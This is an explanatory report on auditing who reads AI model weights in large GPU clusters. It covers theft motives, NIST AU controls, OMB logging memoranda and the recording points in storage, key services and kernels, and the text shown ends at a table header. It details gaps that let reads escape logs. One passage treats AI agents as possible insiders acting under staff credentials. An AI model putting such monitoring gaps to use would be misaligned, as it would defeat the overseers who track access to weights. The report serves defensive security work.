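# Audit logging of access to AI model weights in large GPU clusters

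## What is a record of weight access, and what would it cover?

A trained AI model is stored as a very large collection of numbers called weights, which training adjusted until the model gave useful output. Developers keep the weights in ordinary files, which data center servers must read before the model can answer questions. An audit log of weight access records these reads. Each entry, called an audit record, shows what happened, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome and the identity used, so that someone can later review the action and hold a person accountable for it.

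Banks and hospitals routinely keep logs of this kind, and NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalog of security controls, has a family of requirements for them. Logging access to model weights is awkward because the files are enormous, thousands of machines legitimately use them every day, and anyone who gets one complete copy out of the building has the model.

The log has to cover weight reads, meaning any operation by which a program, person or machine obtains some or all of a model's weights. Examples include opening a file on shared storage, fetching weights from another server's memory, and copying a backup disk. A record might show that at 14:03:22 the evaluation service, running job 8841 on server 412, requested file 217 of 500 from the storage system, which granted the request.

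### Why a copy is enough

RAND's 2024 study of weight theft gives two reasons thieves would want the weights more than any other part of an AI system. The first is that few organizations can afford the computing power, data and expertise needed to produce them. The study puts the reported training cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 at $78 million and that of Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million, and both are now old models. The second is that anyone with the finished weights needs only the model's architecture, which is the plan for how the weights fit together, and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of inference, the use of a trained model to produce output, at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

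A secret architecture is a weak barrier to using stolen weights. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because an engineer could memorize it and many staff need to know it, and adds that a thief might infer it from the weights anyway. Published models make that plausible. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an open-weight model (one whose developer lets anyone download the weights), comes in a common file format called safetensors, in which each file begins with a list of the names and dimensions of its matrices. That list gives a good part of the architecture, though perhaps not all of it, and a thief who stole the weights of a model with a secret design would still have some engineering to do.

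For a model with a public design, even that work is unnecessary. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) describes how to start Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters (individual weights). A single command to vLLM, a program for serving models, downloads the files, spreads them across the machine's GPUs (the processors that do the arithmetic), and starts a server ready for requests. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists four NVIDIA B300 GPUs, half of one server, as sufficient for the compressed version.

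A thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. In *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), Nevo, who directs the RAND center behind the study, said that a developer can monitor customers who use its online interface, but not someone who runs the model independently. Further training can also remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on defending data centers, likewise counts the removal of safety training among the main harms of a theft.

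Copying a model's weights leaves the original files in place and unchanged, and the model goes on serving customers. A checksum, the short fingerprint that administrators use to find altered files, is the same before and after. Some file systems update a "last read" time, but they keep only the latest one, and in a busy cluster the next legitimate read soon overwrites it. Unless something recorded the read or the transfer that followed when it happened, the owner may learn of the theft only when the model turns up somewhere else.

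### From training run to inference server

The weights exist in several forms over a model's life, and each form has its own readers.

During training, the weights change constantly and are held in the memory of the GPUs doing the work. Hardware fails often enough in a large run that the training program saves its state at intervals, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. After a failure, the training servers load the latest checkpoint and resume from it.

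A training checkpoint is several times larger than the model that comes out at the end, because it also holds the working data of the optimizer, the procedure that decides how to change each weight. Under a common recipe (mixed-precision training with an optimizer called Adam) the checkpoint stores four numbers for each parameter:

- the weight in the 16-bit form used for most of the arithmetic, 2 bytes
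- a more precise 32-bit master copy of the same weight, 4 bytes
- a running average of the recent corrections to that weight, 4 bytes
- a running average of the squares of those corrections, 4 bytes

That makes 14 bytes per parameter, though some teams store less. They can leave out the 16-bit weight, since the master copy is enough to regenerate it, or store the averages less precisely. A thief has no use for the averages, and one who can read selectively from a checkpoint with all 14 bytes needs only the 2-byte weights. Reading one-seventh of the data can therefore be enough to copy the whole model.

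Evaluation comes next and usually overlaps with training, as test programs load intermediate checkpoints to measure what the model can do. Fine-tuning programs load a finished set of weights, train it further on narrower material, and write out either a small add-on or a complete new set, which should get the same protection as the original. A typical project leaves behind many such sets. Some are abandoned, but those from late in training may be nearly as good as the one the company sells.

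Before deployment, a conversion program often rewrites the weights with fewer bits per number to save memory. Inkling takes up 1.95 terabytes (TB) at 2 bytes per parameter, while NVIDIA's *Inkling NVFP4* lists the 4-bit checkpoint at about 592 gigabytes (GB), less than a third of that. Unsloth's *Inkling*, documentation from a company that compresses models, reports that a version mixing 6-bit and 8-bit numbers agrees with the original on the most likely next token 99.8% of the time, and that a 270 GB 1-bit version agrees about three-quarters of the time. These are the vendor's own measurements, but the exact figures matter little for logging. A log that covers only the full-precision originals leaves out the copies that are easiest to carry away. A conversion job also reads the weights and produces another copy to protect.

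Finally, the inference servers load the converted weights into GPU memory, often keeping a copy on local disks so they can restart faster. Backup systems may hold more copies.

Programs do nearly all of this reading. Staff start the programs, and a smaller number of people have reasons to handle the files themselves: researchers who study a model's internals, engineers who trace faults in damaged checkpoints, and storage administrators, who can access every file whether or not they open any. RAND observes that most uses of weights do not require flexible read access to the full set, which suggests that the list of people with that access could be short. In practice it has been longer than the work requires. Thiergart said in 2025 that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, a practice Thiergart expected developers to scale back. The data center's records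 do not cover copies on laptops.

Thiergart also argues that security teams should treat AI models as a new type of insider. If an AI agent starts an evaluation job with a researcher's credentials, an audit log that includes only the researcher's name omits the agent that decided to start the job.

### An illustrative cluster

Much of what a log can do depends on quantities, so it helps to assume specific numbers for a hypothetical cluster.

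| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 12,500 | assumed |
| GPUs | 100,000 | 8 per server |
| Model | 1 trillion parameters | assumed |
| Weights | 2 TB | 2 bytes per parameter |
| Weight files | 500 | 4 GB each |
| Running copies | 3,125 | 4 servers per copy |
| Training checkpoint | about 14 TB | about 14 bytes per parameter |

The 2 TB is close to what developers publish. *GLM-5.2 BF16 GGUF*, by the Hugging Face user cfontes, lists a total of about 1.51 TB for the 16-bit files of GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model with 745 billion parameters. At the same 2.03 bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would take up 2.03 TB. Inkling is closer to that size, and its model card lists a requirement of at least 2 TB of GPU memory at 16 bits, though memory is not quite the same measure as file size.

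Weight files contain almost nothing except weights, so their size is very close to the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes per parameter. *GLM-5.3* has 751.2 billion parameters at one byte each and 2.1 billion at two bytes, which gives 755.4 GB, and its published storage figure is 755.7 GB. Z.ai split the weights into 141 files of about 5.4 GB each, so splitting a 2 TB model into 500 files of 4 GB is ordinary.

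Four servers per copy is more of a judgment call. SGLang's *Ling-2.5-1T*, a deployment guide for a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits, requires at least two servers, warns that the weights fill most of the GPU memory on two, and suggests four for better throughput. With four, each of the 32 GPUs holds 62.5 GB of weights and has room for users' requests. Newer or leaner setups can need only one server, with eight GPUs. Thinking Machines Lab lists eight B300 GPUs as enough for Inkling at 16 bits, and inclusionAI's *Ling-2.6-1T* gives instructions for running a trillion-parameter model, stored largely in 8-bit form, on eight GPUs. At one server per copy, the same cluster would hold 12,500 copies. The figure of 3,125 also assumes that every server is doing inference, but a real company would reserve some for training and research. At 2 TB each, 3,125 copies would put 6.25 petabytes of weights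 in GPU memory at once, all for legitimate use.

RAND treats the size of frontier models as an advantage for the defender, because large files make unauthorized copying easier to monitor or prevent. That seems right at the edge of the network, but size helps much less inside the cluster, where a group of four servers normally reads all 2 TB when it starts up.

### Audit log, access control, telemetry and monitoring

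Four systems are involved in a weight read, and people often conflate them. Suppose an engineer with valid permission runs a script at three in the morning that reads all 500 files.

Access control permits or refuses requests to read the weights. It compares the engineer's identity with a list of rules, finds a match and allows the reads. A system can enforce its rules perfectly without keeping a record, and in this case the rules allow reads that the company might later regret.

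Performance telemetry measures machines. It would show that the storage system delivered an extra 2 TB that night and that one network link was heavily loaded. Engineers use these figures to find bottlenecks, so they average them over seconds or minutes and later discard the detail. Losing a few measurements does no harm. The figures usually don't include a user's name, and an extra 2 TB looks the same whether a thief or a restarting server read it.

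Live monitoring acts on events as they arrive. A rule might limit each person to reading ten weight files an hour, and on the eleventh the monitoring system would page a security analyst or cut off the session. The value of live monitoring depends on how quickly it responds and how good its rules are, and it does nothing about events that no rule covers.

The audit log holds 500 records, each with a time, a file, a server, an identity and an outcome. They are still available months later, when someone has a question that no rule anticipated. The log does not prevent access by itself. It has to be more complete than telemetry does, because a missing record may be the one that mattered.

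These systems can use one another's data. The point where access control makes its decision is a good place to write an audit record, because the identity and the file are both known there. Monitoring often works by applying rules to audit records as they come in. Telemetry can serve as a cross-check. If the storage system delivered 2 TB more than the audit records account for, some reads went unrecorded. But a company can have three of the four systems and still lack the other, and a company that says "we log everything" sometimes means that it collects telemetry.

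### What the log is for

An audit log of weight reads has four uses: deterrence, detection, investigation and proof. They make different demands on it.

Deterrence works on people who expect to be identified, and a calculation by Nevo in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris shows why it might matter. Nevo doubts that the head of any leading AI company has 50 employees who each merit 98% confidence that they would not steal the weights. Even if 50 such people existed and all had full read access, the chance that none of them leaked the model would be 0.98^50, or about 36%, which leaves nearly a two-in-three chance of a leak. The 98% is a supposition, and the calculation treats the 50 people as independent. If knowing that every read is logged under their name raised each person's reliability to 99.5%, the chance of a leak would fall to about 22%. Cutting the list to 10 people, with each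 person's reliability still at 98%, would lower it to about 18%. So a log can at best supplement a short access list, and is a poor substitute for one. A log also deters only people who can be punished, so a foreign intelligence service using an employee's stolen password has little to fear from a record that names the employee.

Detection means learning of a theft from the records. Stolen weights cannot be recovered the way a bank can reverse a fraudulent payment, so late discovery helps less than it does with most kinds of fraud. RAND knows of one leading model, and perhaps a second, that leaked and could not be recovered. A log used for detection therefore has to deliver its records quickly, and in a form that a program can search, so that someone can discover the theft before the copy leaves.

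Investigation starts after any suspicion has been raised, and it can tolerate much longer delays. The investigators want to know which files the intruder read, from which server, under whose identity, and what else that identity accessed. The answers can change the response a great deal. In the example cluster, records showing that an intruder read 30 of the 500 files would mean that 6% of the weights had been taken, which is not enough for a working model. Without those records, the company would have to assume that it had lost all of them. For investigation, detail and long storage matter more than speed.

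Proof means using the records to convince someone else, such as a court, a regulator or the company's own board. An outsider will ask whether anybody could have altered the log, especially the people it incriminates or clears. Companies will most want to prove that nobody took the model. A record can show that a read happened, but the absence of one shows that no read happened only if every route to the weights produces records, including backup disks, converted copies and the memory of running servers.

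## What does the NIST audit and accountability family require?

Outside reviewers can judge the logs of US government systems against SP 800-53, the catalog of controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Federal agencies and the contractors who run systems for them must use it, though national security systems follow separate rules. In the companion volume, SP 800-53B, NIST also offers the controls to private companies. An AI developer with no government systems can ignore them or adopt only some of them.

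### How the catalog is built

The catalog divides its controls into 20 families by subject, and audit and accountability (AU) is one of them. A control is a numbered requirement, such as AU-9 on protecting the log. A control enhancement is a numbered addition to a control, such as AU-9(3), which adds cryptographic protection to AU-9. FedRAMP, the federal program that approves cloud services for government use, reprints the whole family in *Audit and Accountability (AU)*. The reprint lists the current version as 5.2.0, which NIST last modified on May 11, 2026. The family has 15 controls and 41 enhancements. The numbering runs to AU-16 because NIST moved the old AU-15, on backup logging, into AU-5(5).

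Few systems need all 56, so SP 800-53B defines three security baselines, low, moderate and high, which contain 10, 16 and 25 of the AU entries. An organization chooses a baseline by rating the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause, and a high rating on any one of these makes the system high-impact. A cluster that holds frontier weights would be high-impact on confidentiality alone. NIST describes the baselines as a starting point, which the organization then tailors to its own risks.

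Most entries also contain blanks, which NIST calls organization-defined parameters. AU-11, for example, requires an organization to keep audit records for a period it chooses. Other blanks are for a review frequency, a list of people to alert or a list of events. Two organizations can therefore meet the same requirement in very different ways.

### Choosing the events and filling in the record

The rest of the family depends on AU-2, which requires an organization to list the types of events its system can log, consult the people who will use the records, and select the types it will log. The organization must also document why the selection is adequate for investigating incidents, and review the selection at an interval it chooses. AU-12 requires the system to generate records of the selected events. The organization names the components that must be able to generate these records and the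 people who may adjust what each component logs.

A selection of "file access" could be read to mean only changes to files, or only failed attempts to open them, and logging either would miss an engineer with valid permission copying the model. A better selection would be something like "every successful or failed read of a file that holds model weights, including checkpoints, converted copies and backups, and every transfer of weights out of a server's memory." AU-12 would then have to cover the storage system, the backup system and all 12,500 servers in the example cluster.

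AU-3 lists what each record must establish: the type of event, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome, and the identities involved. The record described earlier, in which job 8841 on server 412 requested file 217, has all of these. It would still comply if it identified only the evaluation service, because under AU-3 the identity can be that of a program or an object as well as a person. AU-3 does not require the amount of data read, so a program that opens a 4 GB weight file to check the list of matrices at the top could leave the same record as one that copies the whole file. AU-3(1), which is in the high baseline, lets an organization add fields. For weights, the useful ones are the number of bytes returned, the job number, the person who submitted the job, and the model version.

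AU-8 requires time stamps in Coordinated Universal Time, or with a known offset from it, at a precision the organization chooses. One-second precision is too coarse for logging weight reads. At an assumed 10 GB per second, a server reads a 4 GB weight file in 0.4 seconds, so one-second stamps could not show which of two files it read first. AU-8 doesn't require clocks on different machines to agree. At the high baseline, AU-12(1) requires a single system-wide audit trail in which times match to within a tolerance the organization chooses. A five-minute tolerance would comply with AU-12(1) but would make it hard to match a weight read with the network transfer that followed.

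### Storing, reviewing and protecting the records

AU-4 requires enough storage for the chosen retention period. When logging fails, AU-5 requires the organization to alert named people within a set time and take "additional actions" that it defines. At the high baseline, the organization must also send a warning as storage fills up and immediate alerts for failures that it lists in advance.

It is hard to decide whether a cluster should allow weight reads while the log is down. Allowing them leaves no record of who read the weights and gives an intruder a good reason to break the logging first, but blocking them means a fault in the logging system can take the model offline. The U.S. Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) Audit and Accountability (AU) Standard* (2025), which sets one agency's values for the parameters NIST leaves open, has a system overwrite its oldest records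 if it has already sent copies elsewhere, and shut down if it hasn't. A cluster's storage system could instead refuse new weight reads while running copies of the model, which already have the weights in GPU memory, keep serving customers. Only servers that needed to restart would be affected. This would fit AU-5(4), which allows a degraded mode as an alternative to full shutdown but is not in any baseline.

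AU-6 requires someone to review the records at a chosen frequency for chosen signs of trouble, report what turns up, and adjust the effort when the risk changes. Its high-baseline enhancements suit weight reads rather well:

- AU-6(1) brings in automated tools, without which nobody could review the records of thousands of servers.
- AU-6(3) requires analysis across different sets of records. A reviewer could compare the storage system's reads with the job scheduler's list of jobs and look for reads that belong to no job.
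- AU-6(5) combines audit records with other data. Performance data is one of the options, which would cover the cross-check against storage telemetry.
- AU-6(6) adds physical access records, which might show that an engineer was not in the building when someone used the engineer's account at a console there.

AU-7 requires search and reporting tools that support investigations without altering the content or time order of the audit records. AU-7(1) requires that these tools can search by chosen fields, so an investigator should be able to find every read of file 217 in March, or every file that server 412 read on a given night.

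Under AU-9, an organization must protect the log and the logging tools from unauthorized access, modification and deletion, and alert someone when it detects any of these. Unauthorized access matters because a log of weight reads would show a thief where the weights are and whose credentials open them. The high baseline adds storage on a physically separate system (AU-9(2)), cryptographic protection of integrity (AU-9(3)) and a restriction on who may manage the logging (AU-9(4)). These requirements concern unauthorized changes, so they do not clearly cover an administrator who has permission to delete old records and uses it to delete an inconvenient one.

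AU-10, on non-repudiation, requires "irrefutable evidence" that a person, or a process acting for a person, performed certain actions, which the organization chooses. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability* specifies adding, changing, deleting, approving, sending or receiving data, but not reading it. A server that fetches a weight file over the network receives data, but it is less clear whether a program that opens a copy already on its own disk does, so an organization that cares about weights should add reading to the list. "Irrefutable" is a high standard for a record that relies on a password, since anyone who stole the password would produce the same record.

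Of the remaining controls, AU-1 requires a written policy, procedures and an official in charge of them, and AU-11 requires organizations to retain audit records. Two others, AU-13 and AU-16, are outside every security baseline but are useful here. AU-13 covers monitoring outside sites for leaked information, which for a developer would include sites where people share models. In its discussion of AC-23, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* contrasts AU-13 with measures that protect data while the organization still holds it, so AU-13 helps only after a copy has surfaced. AU-16 covers audit information that crosses between organizations. A developer that rents its cluster would want this control because the cluster owner's administrators may also be able to reach the weights.

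### What the high baseline leaves out

The table below lists the 25 entries in the SP 800-53B high baseline, as reproduced in the appendix to the U.S. Department of Education standard. FedRAMP's Class D contains the same entries plus AU-6(4) and AU-6(7).

| Control | Enhancements in the high baseline | Enhancements outside it |
|---|---|---|
| AU-1 Policy and procedures | none | none |
| AU-2 Event logging | none | none |
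| AU-3 Content of records | (1) additional information | (3) limits on personal information |
| AU-4 Storage capacity | none | (1) transfer to alternate storage |
| AU-5 Logging failures | (1) capacity warning, (2) real-time alerts | (3) traffic thresholds, (4) shutdown on failure, (5) alternate logging |
| AU-6 Review and analysis | (1) automation, (3) correlation across repositories, (5) integrated analysis, (6) physical monitoring | (4) central review, (7) permitted actions, (8) full text of privileged commands, (9) nontechnical sources |
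| AU-7 Search and reporting | (1) automatic processing | none |
| AU-8 Time stamps | none | none |
| AU-9 Protection of the log | (2) separate physical system, (3) cryptography, (4) limited group of managers | (1) write-once media, (5) dual authorization, (6) read-only access, (7) different operating system |
| AU-10 Non-repudiation | none | (1) to (4), on binding identities to information and chain of custody |
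| AU-11 Retention | none | (1) long-term retrieval |
| AU-12 Record generation | (1) time-correlated trail, (3) changes by authorized people | (2) standard formats, (4) queries on personal data |
| AU-13, AU-14, AU-16 | outside the baseline | all |

The right-hand column lists many of the controls an organization would want as protection against its own staff. AU-9(5), dual authorization, requires two people to approve the deletion or movement of audit records. The high baseline omits it but includes AU-9(4), which limits log management to a small group. Any member of that group can still act alone, and some members probably also maintain the servers. The U.S. Department of Education requires dual authorization for manual movement or deletion of logs, in case an outside overlay applies AU-9(5) to one of its systems.

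Even AU-9(5) wouldn't stop an insider from switching off logging before reading the weights, since it covers only existing records. The high baseline slightly increases this risk through AU-12(3), which requires that named people be able to change what the system logs within a set time, so that defenders can collect more detail during an attack. The department sets the time at one hour and includes ordinary system administrators among those who can make changes. Its text ties the changes to change-management decisions or to criteria from its security center, which helps, but AU-12(3) doesn't require a second approver. CM-5(4), an enhancement in NIST's configuration management family, requires two-person approval for system changes, and a developer could apply it to the logging settings.

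AU-14, session audit, lets an organization record the content of a user's session under circumstances that it defines. If an administrator opened 500 weight files, compressed them and gave the archive an inconspicuous name, an ordinary read log might show only that the files were opened, while a session recording would also show the commands. AU-6(8) complements this by requiring analysis of the full text of privileged commands on a separate machine.

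NIST had reasons to leave these out of a baseline for every kind of high-impact system. Waiting for a second approver slows down routine work. Session recordings capture passwords and private messages, and AU-14 itself requires consulting lawyers. Both drawbacks look acceptable in a cluster where perhaps a few dozen people can handle the weight files directly. Tailoring is meant for adding controls in cases like this, but a developer that stops at the baseline will never consider them.

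### The blanks decide how strict the controls are

The 25 high-baseline entries contain a total of 41 blanks and multiple-choice selections. Only AU-3, AU-6(3), AU-6(6), AU-7 and AU-9(3) have none. How much the family requires of a weight log depends mostly on what goes into the blanks.

FedRAMP fills in two of the 41 blanks, the list of actions in AU-10 and the list of components in AU-12. Its value for AU-12 is every component "where audit capability is deployed/available", so it might not cover a storage system that can't log reads. The U.S. Department of Education fills in many more, but 16 of its AU entries refer wholly or partly to a White House memorandum, M-21-31, "or successor".

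Young (2021) issued that memorandum, *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents*, as acting head of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) after the SolarWinds intrusion. It graded agencies in four event logging tiers. Agencies at EL0 did not fully meet even the most critical requirements. EL1 required meeting those, EL2 added the intermediate ones, and EL3 covered everything. Agencies had one year to reach EL1, 18 months for EL2 and two years for EL3. The memorandum ranked file access on Linux servers, the usual kind in an AI cluster, as most critical, so a federal agency running the example cluster would have had to log it by the EL1 deadline.

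Vought (2026), in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, rescinded M-21-31 on May 22, 2026 and replaced it with M-26-14. The new memorandum says the old one improved agencies' basic capabilities, but that parts of it, including the requirement to store huge volumes of logs with no obvious use, were impractical or too expensive for most agencies. CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging* (2026) reports that several government watchdogs had found agencies falling short of the old benchmarks. It also quotes Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, who objected that OMB had withdrawn the old rules at least 90 days before the detailed new guidance would exist. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published that guidance, the Logging Reference Architecture, in August 2026.

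The four sets of values compare as follows.

| | FedRAMP | Department of Education | M-21-31 (rescinded) | M-26-14 (in force) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often to review records | no interval; refers to its rules on vulnerability detection | refers to M-21-31 or successor | no general interval; near-real-time forwarding to central systems | no interval; real-time monitoring as an objective |
| How soon to alert when logging fails | not set | minutes; one hour for the failures listed under AU-5(2) | near real time | not set |
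| How long to keep records | not set | refers to M-21-31 or successor | for most logs, 12 months active and 18 months in cold storage | searchable for 6 months, retrievable for 12 |

None of the four specifies how often a person should review the records. The Department of Education also sets its alert times the wrong way round, allowing minutes for the ordinary control and an hour for the stricter "real-time" enhancement. Its AU-8 time-stamp precision follows M-21-31 "or successor", so the standard became looser without anyone editing it when M-26-14 replaced M-21-31 in May 2026. M-21-31 prescribed time stamps in milliseconds. M-26-14 requires only that time stamps be consistently accurate and that clocks follow a traceable source, and leaves further detail to CISA.

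The shorter retention period could matter when weights are stolen. If a stolen model turned up 15 months after the theft, an agency on the old schedule would still have the records in cold storage, while one that kept only the new minimum would no longer have them.

M-26-14 is also inconsistent about the minimum period for keeping logs searchable. One appendix requires six months from everyone. Another sets out a maturity scale that requires three months at Level 3 and six only at Level 4, the highest level. Agencies must reach Level 3 within 320 days of CISA's guidance, around the middle of 2027, but have no deadline for Level 4. Level 4 also includes two approvals for retiring old logs, the memorandum's closest equivalent to AU-9(5).

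The scale's coverage targets fit weights poorly. Level 3 requires an inventory of at least 90% of a system's equipment and software, and usable logs from at least 90% of what is in the inventory. If the example cluster of 12,500 servers only just met both targets, 10,125 servers (81%) would have usable logs. The other 2,375 could hold nearly 600 complete copies of the model, at four servers per copy. The storage system might still record what those servers fetched from it, but not what somebody copied out of their memory or off their local disks. Coverage of 81% might be respectable for an office network, where each machine holds a small part of what an intruder wants.

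NIST's own logging guidance does not provide the missing numbers. SP 800-92 dates from 2006. Its draft replacement, *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), covers only planning and avoids detailed recommendations because needs differ so much between organizations. The draft refers agencies to M-21-31 for current requirements. NIST also asked reviewers, on behalf of OMB and CISA, whether the guide should help organizations decide how long to keep their logs.

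### Can a company comply and still log nothing useful?

Because companies fill in so many of the blanks themselves, a company could satisfy every AU control in the high baseline without recording who reads its weights. Suppose it fills in AU-2 with logons, password changes, firewall events and administrators' commands. AU-12 then requires records of those events only. The company gives each record all the contents in AU-3, signs it, stores it on a separate system, reviews it daily and keeps it for seven years. If an engineer with valid permission logs on and runs an approved program that reads all 500 weight files, the log will show the logon but not the reads.

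No AU control or enhancement seems to require a record each time someone reads sensitive data. The closest is AU-12(4), which covers queries to data sets that contain personal information, but it is not in the baseline.

The best reply is that AU-2 requires the company to explain in writing why the events it chose to log are "deemed to be adequate to support after-the-fact investigations of incidents". For an AI developer, theft of the weights is the most obvious incident to plan for, and investigators would begin by asking which files the thief read. A rationale that left out file reads would look inadequate to any assessor who knew the company developed AI models.

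How well this reply works depends on the assessor. The company itself judges whether its selection of events is adequate, and it could make a respectable case for leaving reads out. It might write that servers read the weights too often for the records to be of much use, and that 2 TB leaving the building would show up in the network logs. An assessor who knew little about AI clusters might well accept that. But network logs would miss a disk carried out of the building, and investigators could not use them to determine whether a thief got 30 files or 500. The rationale also has to cover only investigation after the fact, so a selection could fully meet AU-2 and be no use for catching a theft in progress.

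The rationale is useful mostly because it puts what would have been an unnoticed omission in writing, as a decision others can challenge. It is weaker than a direct requirement, such as the one M-26-14 places on federal agencies. Their logs must identify the items that people and programs accessed and help determine how much data an incident affected. A private developer that adopts SP 800-53 voluntarily doesn't get that requirement with it, and would have to write its own into AU-2 and AU-3(1).

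Even an explicit requirement can produce useless records. According to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, CISA warns in its August 2026 guidance that a fully connected log source may fail in a real incident because its data arrives late, lacks key details, has unreliable time stamps or consists only of summaries. A server that logs "weights loaded" once at startup has that problem. The guidance includes checklists for testing whether a logging plan works in practice, and CISA encourages operators of critical infrastructure to use them too. A developer could run its own test by asking the security team who and what read a particular weight file during a particular hour last month, then comparing the answer with the jobs that actually ran.

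## Where in a cluster can a weight read be recorded?

When a server loads a model, several systems are involved, and each could write an audit record of what it did. A recording point is any place in the cluster where a weight read can produce such a record. No single recording point covers the whole path from storage to GPU, and most are off by default.

### How one copy of the model loads

Suppose the example cluster needs one more running copy of its 2 TB model. The company keeps the master files in an object store, a storage service from which programs fetch files by name over the network. Its servers normally read from a parallel file system, which they all share and which spreads files over many storage machines for speed. A start might go like this:

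1. The scheduler, the program that assigns work to machines, picks four servers and starts the serving program on them. Its log can show the job, the account that submitted it and the servers.
2. If the shared file system doesn't have the weights yet, a staging program copies all 500 files from the object store, which can record each request.
3. If the company encrypts the files, a program asks a key service for the decryption key, and the key service can record that request.
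4. The serving program opens the files. Both the file system and the server's operating system can record this.
5. The data cross the storage network into the servers' main memory, and network equipment can record how much went where.
6. The serving program copies the weights from main memory into GPU memory, 500 GB on each server. This usually leaves no audit record.

Some clusters load weights before any job needs them. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) describes DeepServe, a system that predicts which models it will need and loads them into main memory ahead of time. The record of that read contains the preloading program's identity and the time of the preload, but not the identity of the job that later used the weights.

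### Object stores

An object store is the easiest place to get a complete record, because every request for data passes through the store's software. The record can include the file, the requester and the number of bytes sent.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, does not log reads of stored files by default. AWS's *Logging data events* classes such a read as a "data event", which a customer has to select for each type of resource and pay extra to log. A customer can also choose to log only writes, as one example in the documentation does, in which case the log would show every upload of a new checkpoint but no downloads.

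Even a complete object-store log doesn't record reads of staged copies. If a program copies the weights to the shared file system on Monday, the log will contain that program's requests but not the servers' reads of the copies during the rest of the week.

### Shared file systems

Lustre, an open-source parallel file system common on large clusters, uses metadata servers to look up file names and check permissions. A program first opens a weight file through a metadata server, then fetches the data directly from the storage machines. Lustre's audit records, called changelogs, come from the metadata servers, so they can show that a program opened the file but not how much of it the program read.

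According to the Lustre manual, Lustre limits the volume of records by writing only one per user account and type of access until that account closes the file. This suits a scientific job in which thousands of threads open the same file, but it suits inference less well because thousands of servers may run under one service account. If any of them had a weight file open, an engineer who opened the same file elsewhere under that account might leave no record. A separate Lustre feature, job statistics, counts the bytes each job reads, but it is off by default and discards a job's totals after ten minutes of inactivity.

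Operators have had some reason to leave file openings out of the log. In *Lustre Audit with Changelogs*, Buisson (2017) tested auditing with 32 client machines and found that the changelog file became the bottleneck when the clients saturated the metadata server. Loading a model should put much less load on the metadata server, since it involves a few hundred very large files. Lustre also lets operators choose which events to record on each metadata server, so a company could keep its weights under one of them and record openings only there.

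IBM Storage Scale, a commercial parallel file system, generates each record on the machine that carries out the operation. According to IBM's *Introduction to file audit logging*, the logging covers even root users, the administrators with unlimited powers on a machine, when they work directly on it. IBM's *JSON attributes in file audit logging* lists ten event types, which include opening and closing a file but not reading from it.

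An administrator could easily believe that the file system was logging reads when it wasn't. WEKA's *Audit and forwarding management*, which covers another commercial file system, lists a "read" category of events that contains only directory listings, so someone who selected it and left out "open" would get no records of weight reads. IBM's defect notice *File Audit Logging Unable to Log Events from Non-File System Manager Nodes* describes a fault that kept events on those nodes out of the log even though auditing was on. WEKA does send a special message when it may have lost records, with estimated start and end times for the gap.

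Some storage systems can record reads as well as file opens. AWS's *Auditing file access* lists reads among the events that NetApp's ONTAP software can audit, though ONTAP doesn't log every read when one client reads the same file many times in a row. These logs can show whether a program read a file or only opened it, but not how much it read.

### The key service

In the usual arrangement, a company encrypts its files with a data key and encrypts the data key with a master key that stays inside the key service. To read the files, a program sends the encrypted data key to the service, which checks the requester's permission and returns the key decrypted. The log of these requests can show who unlocked which checkpoint, wherever the encrypted copy was stored, but not how often the program used the key afterward or how much it read.

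If one key covers every checkpoint, the key service's log shows only that someone unlocked a checkpoint, not which one. A cost-saving option on AWS has this effect because the object store fetches a temporary key for a whole bucket (a top-level container of files) and reuses it for a limited time. According to AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys*, the log then records the bucket instead of the file and contains fewer events. AWS also treats callers with the same role and the same access policy as one requester. If all 12,500 servers in the example cluster used one role, a single key request could cover reads by any number of them.

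### The server's operating system

A server's kernel, the core of its operating system, handles requests to open files, including files on local disks that no shared storage system covers. Linux's audit system lets an administrator set a rule to watch a directory of weight files, and the kernel then records each program that opens one for reading. The rule does not record the individual read calls because they would flood the log.

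eBPF, a newer technique, lets administrators attach small programs to events inside a running kernel. One of these could total the bytes each process reads from weight files, which would fill the largest gap in the file system's records. However, many programs load weights by memory mapping, in which the kernel presents a file as if it were part of the program's memory and brings in the data as the program touches it. In *The Ingestion Tax* (2026), mapping a 65 GB model took 0.21 seconds, and most of the remaining 6.75 seconds before the first output was spent bringing in its pages. A tool that counted bytes only at read calls would have missed all of this loading. To record it, the tool would have to follow page faults, the events by which the kernel brings in mapped data, and that takes more processing time.

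A root user can also bypass an audit rule on a directory by reading the underlying disk as raw blocks, so the rules need to cover the disk devices too.

### Schedulers and network records

Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, can log every request to its control server. The log would show who started a job and who opened a command session inside a running one, but not the commands typed there or the files those commands read. Slurm, a scheduler common on research clusters, can keep similar records of jobs. These records are mainly useful for interpreting other logs and tracing a read to a person. A root user who starts a program directly on a server bypasses both systems.

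Network switches can produce flow records, which summarize the traffic between two addresses by time, port and number of bytes. A flow record could show that 500 GB went from the storage machines to server 412, regardless of which software moved it. Like storage telemetry, flow records can therefore be used to check the file system's log, but they can't identify which file was transferred. Coverage also tends to be poor on the separate high-speed network between GPUs, where weights travel alongside huge volumes of other data and ordinary flow-recording tools may not reach.

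The following table gives the usual default for each recording point and the people who could turn it off.

| Recording point | On by default? | Who can switch it off |
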